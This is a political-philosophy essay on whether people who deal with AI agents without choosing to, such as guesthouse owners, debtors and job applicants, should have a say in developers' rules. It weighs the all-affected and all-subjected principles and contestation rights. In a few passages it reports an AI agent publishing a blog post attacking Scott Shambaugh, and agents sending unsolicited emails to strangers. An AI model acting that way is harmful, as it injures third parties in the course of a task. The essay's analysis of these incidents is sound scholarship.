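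The philosopher Carol Gould takes a more moderate position on companies in general. According to Fung and Gray, she thinks the principle is mainly useful for identifying outsiders affected by an organisation's decisions, and that these outsiders need democratic input but not necessarily the same participation rights as insiders. For a developer, this might mean consulting hoteliers on the rules for enquiries without giving them votes on the rest of its business. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also treats democratic control as a matter of degree, and sets out a series of levels that organisations can use to judge their progress.

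The timing of a consultation can matter as much as who takes part. Geurts, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2026) observe that existing efforts often involve people only after somebody else has set the key boundaries of an AI system. Guesthouse owners would be in this position if a developer decided not to limit how many enquiries its agents could send, and only then asked the owners how the agents should word them.

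## The objection that almost everyone would qualify

Anyone with a public email address or phone number may hear from an agent next year, but neither they nor the agents' developers can know in advance who will. The version of the all-affected principle that Robert Goodin prefers gives a say to everyone a decision might affect. That would include practically everybody, a fault critics call overinclusion, and "people who deal with agents without choosing to" would no longer describe a particular group.

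The problem extends beyond email. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, observes that people could always have spent a dollar or an hour on something else. If an engineer spends a week building a limit on enquiries, anyone who would have benefited from a different week's work has a possible interest in that decision.

### How many people agents might contact

By a rough calculation, the group could come to include almost everyone. Suppose 10 million agents are in use, about the number of Muse accounts Meta reported in October, and each contacts five strangers a week. That makes 2.6 billion contacts a year. If these were spread at random across 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, each person would receive about 7.9 a year on average. The chance of a given person receiving none would be about e^−7.9, or 0.04%, so only about 125,000 people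 would hear from no agent all year.

The random spread is the least realistic of these assumptions, because agents have more reason to write to businesses than to anyone else. If nine contacts in ten went to businesses, everyone else would receive about 0.8 contacts a year each, and roughly 45% of them would hear from no agent in a given year. After ten years at that rate, 0.04% would still not have heard from one.

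The guesthouse owner receives 60 enquiries a day, or 21,900 a year, nearly 2,800 times the average. The difference in lost time is even greater. If deleting an email takes five seconds, the average person loses 39 seconds a year, while the owner, who spends three minutes on each reply, loses 1,095 hours.

### Goodin's reply

Goodin accepted that the group would include almost everyone. Lagerspetz quotes his conclusion that the principle supports giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Goodin conceded that this was impractical but thought institutions should come as close to it as they could. He also argued that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote more or less at random, their votes would cancel out, and the people affected would decide the result.

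Random votes do not cancel out exactly, however. If 330 million people each voted by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides would typically be around 18,000 votes. Suppose 3,200 guesthouse owners, all losing three hours a day, voted together for a limit on enquiries. They would win about 57% of the time, not much more than the 50% they could expect if they also voted at random.

Lagerspetz thinks that if people voted only on their interests, those with nothing at stake would not vote, and the owners would then always win. But real voters also act on trivial or mistaken interests, on prejudice, and on a wish to control how other people live. Many of the 330 million also have something at stake, because travellers save money when agents write to many guesthouses. If 51% of the 330 million voted against a limit for this reason, they would win by 6.6 million votes.

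Lagerspetz also doubts that institutions can come "close" to Goodin's ideal in any useful sense. If the ideal group is everyone, every workable group falls short, and the principle no longer solves the boundary problem. A developer could not use it to decide whether 3,200 guesthouse owners would be a better approximation than 500 people chosen by lot. This is a serious problem if the principle depends only on whether a decision might affect someone, but less serious if it also depends on how much, because the developer then has a way to compare the groups.

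Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, defends a version of this second kind. He thinks a decision affects people if its possible outcomes differ in value for them. Suppose a group would lose 10 units of whatever matters under one policy and nothing under the alternative. The group has 10 units at stake whichever policy is chosen, so we can decide whether to include the group before we know the result. By the same reasoning, the guesthouse owner has a stake in whether agents may phone businesses, even if the developer decides that they may not.

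Where an effect is only probable, Arrhenius would scale people's influence to its probability, which would leave most people with little or no influence over most decisions. This is sensible for remote possibilities, but if agents' emails were spread at random, the average person would have a 99.96% chance of receiving at least one in a year. Scaling by probability would therefore exclude almost no one, so any narrowing of who gets a say has to be based on the size of the effect, which is tiny.

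Hultin Rosenberg (2020, *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*) would give a say only to people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the authority and capacity to make. Applied to a developer, this limit would exclude far-fetched effects and decisions that only other companies can make. It would still include nearly everyone who deals with AI agents without choosing to, because a developer can easily foresee that its agents will email strangers.

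### A threshold of seriousness

If only people who lose at least an hour a year to agents had a claim, the owner would qualify and the average person wouldn't. Fung's threshold would probably give the same result.

But the small losses are large in total. At five seconds each, 2.6 billion emails take up 3.6 million hours, about as much as 2,000 people work in a year. Nobody who loses 39 seconds has much reason to complain, so a threshold may leave no one to speak for the people who bear this loss.

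Rare but serious harms are harder to deal with. If one contact in a million harmed someone as badly as the agent's blog post harmed Scott Shambaugh, there would be 2,600 victims a year. All of them would be well above the threshold, but nobody could identify them in advance. If the threshold applies to actual harm, victims get a say only after they have been harmed. If it applies to possible harm, all 330 million people qualify again, because each has about a 1 in 127,000 chance of becoming a victim in a given year.

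### A say in proportion to stake

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend giving people votes in proportion to their stake in a decision. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, and each person has a large stake in passing a different proposal and a small stake in defeating the other two. If votes are equal, every proposal fails by two votes to one, but if votes are proportional, all three pass and each person gets the result that matters most to them. The same could be true of a guesthouse owner who wants fewer enquiries, a restaurateur who wants no automated calls and a programmer who wants no blog posts attacking individuals.

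If votes were proportional to time lost, the owner's vote would count about 100,000 times as much as the average person's. About 3,200 such owners would have as much say as everyone else combined, although they would receive less than 3% of the contacts. The people who lose 39 seconds would keep a small say, which is an improvement on the threshold. The 2,600 future victims would do less well because, until the harm happens, their stake is only a risk they share with 330 million people, most of whom will never think about it.

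Stakes can include money as well as lost time, so a developer that earns a fortune from booking agents could claim more votes than all the guesthouses together. Lagerspetz recalls that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid, and that defenders of such systems argued that people with more property had more at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that having a large sum of money at stake does not necessarily mean having a strong interest, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

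Angell and Huseby also mention that collecting information about people's stakes might invade their privacy. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) describes a scheme that needs no such information, because everyone gets the same number of points each year to spend on the issues they care about most. With 100 points each, 3,200 owners could put 320,000 points behind a limit on enquiries, but they would lose if one other person in a thousand spent a single point against it.

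### Repeated or unavoidable contact

Goodin argues in the same chapter that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together because living close together made their dealings more frequent, varied, deep and certain. He thinks these four features are what matter, so people who have such dealings at a distance should share decisions too.

A test based on frequency of contact would clearly separate the owner, with 21,900 contacts, from the average person, with 7.9. But it would exclude Shambaugh, whom one agent attacked over one rejected contribution, and the rival guesthouse that loses bookings because agents never write to it. It would also include a hotel chain whose own software answers 10,000 enquiries a day without troubling anyone. Goodin points out that one meeting with an oncologist can matter more than many routine encounters, and giving weight to the depth of contact would include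 Shambaugh. A test based on certainty of contact would exclude almost no one, since nearly everyone can expect to hear from an agent.

Counting only unavoidable contact comes closer to identifying what is wrong with the enquiries. Most people can delete an agent's email unread, but the owner can't ignore the inbox without also ignoring guests. But people can often avoid contact by giving something up. If the owner gave up email and lost a fifth of the guesthouse's bookings as a result, the agents' enquiries would stop and, under this test, the owner would lose the claim to a say, even though the owner might be worse off than before.

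### Samples and representatives

A developer could choose a panel by lot to speak for the people its agents turn out to contact, rather than try to identify the right people in advance. This is easier than representing future generations, who can't sit on a panel, because nearly everyone agents will contact next year is already alive and could be chosen. Tännsjö argues that present decisions can't affect people several generations away, so the principle doesn't require those people to participate.

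A random panel of 500 people would represent the average recipient well. But it would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of the 3,200 hard-pressed guesthouse owners, and about a 0.4% chance of including any of next year's 2,600 victims. If the developer instead chose 500 contacts at random and invited the people who received them, the owners would get 13 or 14 seats. If it chose 500 of the hours that people had lost, they would get about 250. The developer's choice of what to sample would therefore largely determine the balance of power on the panel. Sampling contacts or lost hours would also leave out bystanders such as the rival owner, who had received no messages.

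A trade association could speak for the guesthouses, and somebody like Shambaugh could speak for future victims. Lagerspetz notes that organisations often hear from affected people as members of groups rather than as individuals. However, he counts representation as participation only if the people represented can authorise their representative. Next year's victims can't do that as a group, because they don't yet know who they are. Shambaugh might argue their case well and get them better rules, but on this view that would protect them without giving them a say. All 330 million people could elect a representative for whoever later needed one, but that would require the enormous electorate that the panel was supposed to avoid.

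### Decisions that do concern everyone

A very large group is a problem only if the decision doesn't concern most of its members. In Arrhenius's example, the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, doesn't concern Icelanders, but the teachers' choice of hairspray might if it destroyed the ozone layer. A travel app's limit on messages to guesthouses in Cornwall is like the curriculum, while a default in a widely used model, such as whether its agents may email strangers without asking the user first, is more like the hairspray. If the default affects people all over the world, they all have a claim to a say in it, even if that is inconvenient.

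For governments, Goodin proposes giving decisions of this sort to a higher tier in which everyone affected has one vote, and leaving local matters to local voters. He thinks equal votes are fair if the higher tier decides enough different matters for people's stakes to balance out. A body that voted only on enquiries would fail this condition, and the guesthouse owners would lose every time. A body that set all of a model's defaults would come closer, but small businesses that answer their own emails and phones might still have more at stake than other people in nearly every vote.

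### Having a claim and being heard

The objection is strongest if everyone with a claim must have an equal vote. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren replies that including so many people no longer looks absurd once their influence can take other forms and depend on the interests at stake. Arrhenius suggests some people might have a veto, while others could make proposals or join the discussion. Even Lagerspetz, who rejects the all-affected principle as a basis for equal votes, thinks people have a right to be heard when a decision significantly affects their lives.

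A developer can therefore accept that 330 million people have a claim without asking all of them what they think. Answering would take them 5.5 million hours at one minute each, more than the 3.6 million hours they lose to the emails. Publishing the proposed rule and accepting comments is probably enough for somebody who loses 39 seconds a year. A guesthouse owner who loses 1,095 hours has a good case for being asked directly before the developer settles on a limit.

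## The claim that only those subject to rules should have a say

Some housing associations admit only flat owners as members but make rules for everyone in the building. Suppose one bans washing machines after nine in the evening. Tenants must obey the ban, though they had no vote on it. Neighbours in the next building sleep better because of the ban, but it doesn't require them to do anything. In *The Boundaries of Democracy*, Beckman (2023) argues that a democratic housing association would give its tenants a vote. The neighbours would have no such claim, even if the noise had troubled them more than anyone.

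The all-subjected principle gives people a say in a rule if it binds or coerces them, but not merely because it affects them. Robert Dahl, who had earlier given the all-affected principle its modern form, wrote in 1989 that a democracy should include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association". Under this principle, Nozick's suitors get no say in whom the woman marries because, as Beckman points out, she gives no orders to the men she turns down and so isn't ruling them. The principle would also exclude most of the 330 million people whom agents might email, since they can delete an email without having to obey a rule.

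Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, notes that being "subject" to laws could mean either that a government can force people to comply with them or that the laws bind people whether or not anyone enforces them. Both are usually true in a state, but private companies make many rules and have no police.

### Subjection as coercion

In 2008 the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued that foreigners should have a say in a state's border controls, because the state uses and threatens force against them as well as against its citizens. *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010) defends the argument against David Miller. Abizadeh holds that a state coerces people both when its officers use force on them and when its laws authorise force or threaten punishment. He argues that these laws restrict people's autonomy, so everyone subject to them should be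 able to take part in making them.

Miller objected that a threat is coercive only if it makes people do something fairly specific, such as paying a tax, or leaves them with too few worthwhile options. In his example, Jane tells Peter that she won't join him for dinner if he chooses a particular Thai restaurant. Peter can go somewhere else, and nobody would say she had coerced him. Abizadeh agrees, but replies that if Jane threatened to kill or imprison Peter for going there, the threat would plainly be coercive, even though he could still eat at any other restaurant. Abizadeh seems right. Miller's view would also exempt many ordinary laws from the need for democratic approval, including the law against murder, because they only tell people what not to do.

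What the two agree on matters more for AI agents. Both accept that a threat of harm other than violence can be coercive if it leaves people without an adequate range of options. A travel app doesn't threaten anyone with violence, but it could threaten to stop sending guests to a guesthouse. If the guesthouse has plenty of other ways to find guests, the threat is like Jane refusing to come to dinner. If it has none, the threat is much closer to coercion.

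Others would narrow the range of coercion that counts. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that a state owes a say only to people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely, which would exclude a tourist visiting for a week. In *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem*, Miglino (2021) looks at how far coercion limits a person's autonomy, and still concludes that would-be migrants should have a say in migration policy.

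### Subjection as being bound

Beckman thinks people are subject to an organisation if it claims the right to direct them and at least some people accept that claim. On this account, coercion is neither necessary nor sufficient. A stamp club that moves its meetings to Tuesdays threatens no one, but it tells its members what they ought to do, and a member who ignores the decision is still subject to it. Terrorists who threaten to set off a bomb give everyone a good reason to stay away, but nobody has a duty to obey them.

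On this reading, a company's employees are subject to its decisions because it claims the right to direct their work and they generally accept that right. A developer of AI agents claims no such right over guesthouse owners. Its engineers would therefore have a better claim to a say in the company's rules than the people its agents write to. Even the engineers' claim is conditional, because Beckman's principle only identifies who should take part if an organisation ought to be democratic. It doesn't show that a software company ought to be.

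### People whom nobody rules but somebody harms

The obvious objection to the all-subjected principle is that people can suffer terribly from a decision that requires nothing of them. American law doesn't bind Mexicans living across the border, so the principle would give them no vote on the nuclear test in Arrhenius's example. It would also have given Scott Shambaugh no say in the rules of the agent that attacked him, since those rules didn't require him to do anything. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* criticises the principle for treating democracy as mainly about controlling states, when even powerful states no longer control much of what shapes their citizens' lives.

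Beckman accepts an even harder case, the government that Germany set up in occupied Poland in 1939, which ruled by terror and aimed to exterminate part of the population and exploit the rest. Beckman argues that officials pursuing such aims could not seriously claim moral authority, so the Poles were not "subjects" in the relevant sense and the principle gave them no claim to take part. There were overwhelming reasons to replace that government with a democratic one, but Beckman thinks they come from other parts of political morality. This position is consistent, but it means the principle gives people no claim to a say when they live under the worst kind of power.

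Defenders of the principle reply that people can be entitled to fair treatment without being entitled to take part. Miller gives the example of a selection committee, which should consider job candidates impartially but shouldn't invite them to join. The argument is persuasive in Shambaugh's case, because he needed the agent not to publish an attack on him, and a vote on its personality file would have been an indirect way to prevent that. It is less persuasive for the Mexicans, whose lack of a vote was what allowed the Americans to put the test at the border.

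Miller also admits that the principle can be too narrow. A residents' association that plans to plant trees and repaint buildings isn't binding or coercing anyone, but a resident should surely be able to take part in the discussion.

The principle may also include too many people. Robert Goodin points out that states now make laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to foreigners anywhere in the world, which seems to make nearly everyone a subject of several governments. Miller answers that subjection counts only when it shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. Few people outside America have ever changed their plans because of an American law on drug trafficking. Miller thinks subjects should have a say because a body with this much influence over their lives may come to dominate them, and a voice in its decisions offers some protection.

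### When a private company rules

Companies can have that kind of influence too. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that many employers govern their workers, because they give orders, punish disobedience and allow workers almost no say. She doesn't think the freedom to resign changes this, just as Italians' freedom to emigrate didn't make Mussolini any less a dictator.

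Anderson's workers have a boss, but the guesthouse owner takes orders from nobody. Philip Pettit's theory of domination, in *Republicanism* (1997), applies more widely. Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never uses that power. Abizadeh makes a related point with the example of a happy servant whose enlightened master gives her plenty of freedom. She has no wish to leave, but she would be beaten if she tried. Similarly, a developer might treat guesthouses well for years while remaining free to change their terms of business overnight.

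In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Seth Lazar argues that companies govern when their software mediates dealings between other people, because these companies shape who can reach whom and on what terms. They can do this by designing the software to make some dealings easy and others impossible, without giving any orders. An agent that finds rooms for travellers puts its developer in this position between travellers and guesthouses.

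These arguments suggest three questions about any norm that a private company sets:

- Does the norm fix what the person must do?
- Can the person refuse at a bearable cost?
- Can the person get the same good elsewhere?

A person is subject to a norm if it fixes what they must do and they can neither do without what is on offer nor get it elsewhere. A collector isn't subject to the terms of the only dealer selling a rare stamp, because the collector can do without it. Nobody can do without food, but a supermarket's customers aren't subject to its rules if they can shop at a competitor nearby.

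The question about conduct uses Beckman's idea that ruling people means directing them, but doesn't require the ruler to claim a moral right to do so. This makes the test broader than Beckman's principle. It is also broader than Abizadeh's because it doesn't require a threat. A company could become impossible to avoid simply because its product was popular.

### The test applied to five people

The easiest case is someone who receives a single email from an agent. This person isn't subject to the developer's rules, because no norm requires a reply and they lose nothing by deleting the email.

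Now suppose that £105,000 of the guesthouse's £150,000 yearly income comes through one company's agents, which drop any guesthouse that takes more than ten minutes to reply. If the owner refused to deal with them and half of their guests found another way to book, the guesthouse would still lose £52,500 in income. That is more than its yearly profit of £30,000, and savings on breakfasts and laundry would be unlikely to make up the difference. Unless another service could replace those bookings, the owner is subject to the ten-minute rule.

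The answer is less clear if the £105,000 comes in equal parts from five companies. Refusing one would then cost £10,500 on the same assumption, about a third of the profit, which is painful but perhaps bearable. But if all five had the same ten-minute rule, the owner would be no freer than before. Applying the test to one company at a time would miss this. Beckman holds that social norms such as table manners give nobody a claim to a say, because nobody decides them. A rule that five companies share is different, because each company decided to adopt it and could change it.

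The debtor owes £2,400, and the lender has told its agent to accept no repayment plan longer than 12 months. She must therefore pay at least £200 a month, when a 24-month limit would have allowed her to pay £100. If she refuses, the lender may take her to court, and other lenders may not want to refinance the debt, so she is subject to this rule. The lender could reply that she chose to borrow, but she didn't thereby agree to every policy it might later adopt.

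By contrast, the borrower isn't subject to the lender's rule on how often its agent may phone her. The rule requires nothing of her, because she can let the phone ring. Yet ten calls a day might distress her more than the higher payments. The all-affected principle handles this case better, because it can give her a claim to a say in both rules.

The job applicant must answer an agent's questions on video for 20 minutes and cannot speak to a person instead. If only one employer does this, she can apply to others. If most employers in her field buy the same interviewing agent and keep its default settings, she can avoid it only by changing careers, so she is subject to its rules. Miller's point about selection committees is a good reason not to let her help choose who gets the job, but it is not a reason to deny applicants a say in whether the agent should allow extra time for people who stammer.

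A last example is a shop that agents can find only if it adopts a particular payment protocol, which fixes how the shop must list its goods and accept money. If most customers shop through agents and the agents recognise no other protocol, the shop has no practical alternative. Beckman might deny that the shop is subject to anything, because the protocol's designers offer a standard without claiming a right to make shops use it. That distinction matters little to a shopkeeper who would go out of business by refusing the standard.

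The table compares these results with those of the all-affected principle, using Fung's threshold of regular or deep effects.

| Person | Affected enough for a say? | Subject to the company's norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of one email | No | No |
| Guesthouse owner | Yes | Yes, if one company's agents bring most of the bookings |
| Debtor | Yes | To the limit on repayment plans, but not to the rule on calls |
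| Job applicant | Yes | Only if most employers use the same agent |
| Shop | Yes, if adopting the protocol is a burden | Yes |

The all-affected principle is usually the broader of the two, but not always. A large retailer might need the protocol as badly as the small shop does, yet have engineers who can install it in an afternoon. The retailer would be subject to the protocol but hardly affected by it.

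### Whether a model specification binds anyone but the model

A developer could object that its model specification binds only the model. The passage on negotiations in *Claude's Constitution*, for example, gives instructions to Claude but none to the other side. The guesthouse owner is free to reply to an agent at any time or not at all. Beckman's account supports this objection. On that account, a decision that doesn't claim to direct other people is private and gives them no claim to take part, however much it affects them.

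However, instructions to one party can control what another does. From the mid-1930s, the United States Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, had property valuation standards that counted the presence of "incompatible racial and social groups" nearby as an adverse influence. The standards didn't order any family to live anywhere. But over the next three decades, the agency insured the mortgages on a third of the country's new housing and strongly influenced private insurers. *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle* (Hayward, 2024) explains that a white buyer in Detroit who wanted a government-backed mortgage had to buy in an exclusively white area. White buyers moved to the new suburbs in huge numbers.

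Hayward calls this structural power, the power of norms that have become part of institutions and reward some choices while penalising others. A default in a widely used agent could work in the same way. If the agent drops guesthouses that reply slowly, owners will soon be checking their phones at dinner, even though the developer has instructed only its software. Such power depends on scale. If only one small lender had used the racial standards, they would have been just as unjust, but buyers could have gone to another lender.

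The comparison is limited because the housing agency was part of the government and had public money behind it, whereas a developer may lose its position to a competitor within a year. Hayward also uses the example to broaden the all-affected principle rather than defend the all-subjected one. She thinks people should be able to shape the relations of power that limit their choices, including those that can't be traced to anyone's decision. A developer's default is easier to deal with because somebody chose it and can change it.

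Another possible reply from developers is that a guidebook that lists only hotels with private bathrooms also puts pressure on hotels, but nobody thinks hotels should vote on what goes into it. Readers trust the guidebook because hotels don't control it. This is a good argument against giving guesthouses a say in how agents rank them, but it doesn't apply to the terms on which the two sides do business, such as how quickly an owner must reply or who pays for a late cancellation. Travellers don't need those terms to be independent of guesthouses, and only the travellers' side sets them now.

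The argument from scale covers only norms that outsiders have to meet. A rule on how many guesthouses an agent may write to requires nothing of their owners, so by itself it gives them no claim under the all-subjected principle. But suppose one company's agents send all 60 of an owner's daily enquiries, bring in most of the bookings and drop any guesthouse that doesn't reply. The owner must then spend three hours a day answering or lose those bookings. Another owner, whose guests nearly all book by phone, could ignore the same 60 enquiries.

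## Whether protection and complaint rights are enough

Guido van Rossum told an AI Village agent that emailed him to stop, but didn't ask for a say in how the AI Village ran its agents. Scott Shambaugh asked the person running the agent that had attacked him to shut it down. The AI Village banned unsolicited emails the day after one of its agents sent Rob Pike a thank-you email, much faster than any consultation would have been.

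People who want agents to leave them alone may see a consultation as one more interruption. If 20 developers each asked the guesthouse owner for two hours of advice a year, this would take 40 hours of the owner's time. That would be worthwhile only if the advice saved more than 40 of the 1,095 hours a year that enquiries take.

### The case for protection alone

The law already covers many of the worst things agents might do to strangers. A person who uses an agent to get money by lying commits fraud, just as they would if they told the lies themselves. Nuisance and harassment laws can deal with repeated calls, privacy laws with the misuse of personal information, and contract law with a guest who cancels too late.

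Riedl and Desai think an agent should be loyal to its principal except where that would break the law. In their view, an agent that picks a vendor because the vendor opposes animal cruelty may be putting its developer's values ahead of its user's interests. By the same reasoning, an agent that stopped after five enquiries to spare guesthouse owners might miss a cheaper room for its user. Strangers would then have only the protection of the law, which allows 60 polite enquiries a day.

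Legislatures can change that, and the guesthouse owner helps elect them. New laws would probably have to cover developers as well as travellers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that rules aimed only at users are unlikely to work, partly because users may struggle to predict how an AI system will affect third parties. But a legal limit on how many enquiries one company's agents may send would still be protection. *Power to the People?* (2022), which supports participation in AI development, warns that participation exercises run by private companies can't replace democratic politics. Owners and travellers can both vote legislators out at the next election, whereas a developer can choose who sits on its panel.

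Consultation also favours people with the time or staff to take part. A hotel chain can send a lobbyist to a weekday meeting while a guesthouse owner is cleaning rooms. If the chain has software that answers agents automatically, it may oppose a limit on their enquiries, because the enquiries burden its smaller competitors more. The developer could then truthfully say that it had consulted hotels and that they wanted no limit, without having heard from the guesthouse owner.

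### Himmelreich against democratising AI

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) makes a general case against involving more people in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that participation duplicates existing democratic institutions and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) quotes his remark that marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to organise effectively. He also considers participation morally short-sighted. For example, a panel of hoteliers might ask for a limit of five enquiries per trip and forget travellers in wheelchairs, whose agents may have to write to 30 places to find a room without steps.

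Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. A consumer regulator that had to hear from guesthouse owners before setting a limit might satisfy him. His argument therefore counts much more against company panels than against input through public bodies.

Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. Nobody would take a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text to mean that voters had approved of replacing translators with AI. Similarly, a law that makes agents disclose that they are AI doesn't settle how many enquiries they may send. Wielinga and Buijsman limit their claim to choices that give somebody a dominating influence over other people's lives. Without this limit, their reply could imply that customers have a right to vote on shops' opening hours, which they don't, because the law also leaves that choice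 open. Whether existing law is enough for the guesthouse owner therefore depends on how much the owner relies on agents for bookings.

They suggest reducing the burden on participants by paying them and asking them to help govern AI rather than design it, since design takes more work. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, adds that cities already pay for consultations about physical infrastructure. It would let residents decide on objectives and acceptable risks, and leave technical settings to experts. Paying 50 guesthouse owners £300 a day for two days would cost a developer £30,000, a trivial sum for a company with millions of users. Organised interests could still dominate the discussion, as the paper acknowledges, but choosing the owners by lot would help.

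The alternative to participation also favours organised groups. Parthasarathy and Katzman (2024), in *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, argue that leaving AI to governments and companies reinforces the power of a few well-connected businesses. A guesthouse owner who can't attend a developer's meeting is unlikely to have much influence on a legislature either.

### The case for input

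Companies that write rules for agents often can't see how those rules burden other people. A travel app's records show how many enquiries its agents sent and how quickly guesthouses replied. An owner who answers each of 60 enquiries within ten minutes looks like a satisfied partner, though the owner has spent three hours replying and probably missed dinner. This is a good reason to ask owners about their experience, but a survey might do that as well as a seat on a panel. As Wielinga and Buijsman point out, if better results are the only reason for participation, any other method that achieves them is just as good.

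Protection is also insecure if the people who grant it can take it away. Suppose a developer lets its agents write to at most ten guesthouses per trip, and a competitor then advertises agents that write to 50. The developer might drop its limit within a week, and a guesthouse owner could do nothing to stop it. On Philip Pettit's account of domination, the owner has a complaint even if the developer keeps the limit, because the owner depends on the developer's goodwill.

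But a company can abolish a panel as easily as a limit. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that companies that run consultations also decide which questions to ask and whether the recommendations are feasible. The danger that a company will withdraw protections is therefore a reason to want safeguards it can't remove by itself. A right to vote on the company's rules might be one, but so might an act of parliament.

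The remaining argument is that ruling people without giving them a voice wrongs them, whether or not it harms them. Wielinga and Buijsman support this partly with an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was, but explaining how the algorithm worked had no such effect. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may simply have realised that the algorithm had found the best division. The experiment also measured whether people felt the process was fair, and a company might produce that feeling with a consultation it intended to ignore.

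Wielinga and Buijsman's other argument doesn't depend on how people feel. They follow Iris Marion Young, who held that people live under domination if others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation". An owner who must reply to one company's agents within ten minutes or lose most of the guesthouse's bookings is in this position. Even if the deadline were sensible, the developer would be deciding how the owner spends every evening, and the owner would have no influence over the developer in return. Wielinga and Buijsman leave open how much control over someone's actions amounts to domination, but a single unwanted email clearly isn't enough.

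In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling object to designing AI merely to follow its users' intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither approach takes seriously the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it influences. Those people include nearly everyone who hears from an agent, since even one email influences somebody. Gabriel and Keeling would instead rely on principles that emerge from fair processes. However, a fair process needn't involve everyone the AI influences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions gathering views from a representative sample of society or from the communities that AI affects most.

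### Contestation as a middle position

Outsiders can have some power over rules without helping to write them. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares citizens to authors when they vote and to editors when they challenge laws, for instance in court. An editor can reject or amend an article, and she also influences articles she never touches, because writers anticipate her objections. Similarly, a developer might allow an hour from the start if it knew that owners could challenge its ten-minute deadline before an impartial body.

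Pettit thinks democracies need citizens to act as both authors and editors. Elections help identify policies that the government might otherwise overlook, and challenges help remove policies that serve only a faction. Guesthouse owners could use a right of challenge against a deadline that suits only the travel app. They would find it harder to challenge the lack of a limit on enquiries, because there is no rule to strike out. Pettit allows that editors sometimes become something like co-authors, so a complaint might persuade the developer to write a limit. But owners don't elect the developer's managers, so a right to complain would give them only half of what Pettit thinks citizens should have.

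Cohen and Suzor defend people's right to contest decisions, especially those made by companies. Consultations tend to be rushed and narrow, and a company may not know whom to invite, because new uses of a general-purpose model keep affecting new people. A right to challenge decisions later gives those people a chance to object. Cohen and Suzor argue that this works only if outsiders can organise, powers are separated, and people can get information from independent sources.

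The ability to organise matters most where each person loses very little. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found that when AI tangibly harms identifiable people, those directly affected usually start the challenge, while public-interest groups can act for people exposed to more diffuse harms. For example, a consumer group could complain about a billion unwanted emails, though hardly any of the recipients would bother to.

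### What a complaint needs

To challenge an agent's action, an outsider needs to know that it happened, who is responsible and where to complain, and must be able to get a remedy if the complaint succeeds. A complaint can fail if any of these is missing. Australia's government heard nothing about the Medicare breach for 84 days. Shambaugh could read the attack on him but couldn't find out who ran the agent. Ernie Smith knew which company was behind the unwanted sales pitches he received, but its founder didn't answer him.

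Notifying the people an agent affects is difficult when the agent works across many systems. An agent might change another person's account through a software connection without sending that person a message. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes identifying and notifying everyone affected as a serious engineering and governance problem for agents with broad access to a company's tools.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) would require agents to disclose their principals and purpose. That would make it easier to find whoever is responsible, but it could also reveal to dozens of guesthouses where a traveller was thinking of going on holiday. Shi and DiFranzo propose a less intrusive method that gives each action its own identifier. A guesthouse owner could give the travel company the identifier from an enquiry, and the company would look up its records without revealing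 the traveller's name.

Somebody must then have the power to act on the complaint. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls for a forum that can question the responsible party, judge what the AI did and impose sanctions, none of which a feedback form can do. A company can refund a payment, but even a powerful forum can't give recipients back the time they spent reading an email. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend stronger checks before an agent takes an irreversible action.

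### An audit of 63 public documents

Shi and DiFranzo's audit shows how much of these mechanisms developers and researchers describe publicly. Shi and DiFranzo chose 63 documents with enough detail to show how an agent worked, including research papers, technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each feature, they recorded whether a document described it clearly, described it partially, left it unclear or showed that it was missing.

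The standards were fairly strict. A recovery mechanism had to undo, pause, repair or compensate for an effect on the outside world, so simply retrying a failed task didn't count. A feedback form counted as clear contestability only if the document described a route from the form to a review.

| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or records of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
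| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 3 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Many results for recovery and contestability were partial, which suggests that many writers had considered these problems but hadn't worked out a procedure. For example, they mentioned human review or feedback but often didn't explain when the review took place or whether the person affected would get an answer with reasons.

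Companies may have procedures that these documents leave out, since a research paper about whether an agent can book flights need not describe the airline's complaints desk. The sample also wasn't representative. The audit is good evidence that people who write about agents explain how to record actions far more often than how to challenge them, but it doesn't show how many companies would correct a mistake if a stranger complained. Shi and DiFranzo suggest studying that directly, by testing complaint systems and interviewing affected people who never chose to use an agent.

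### Which arguments apply to whom

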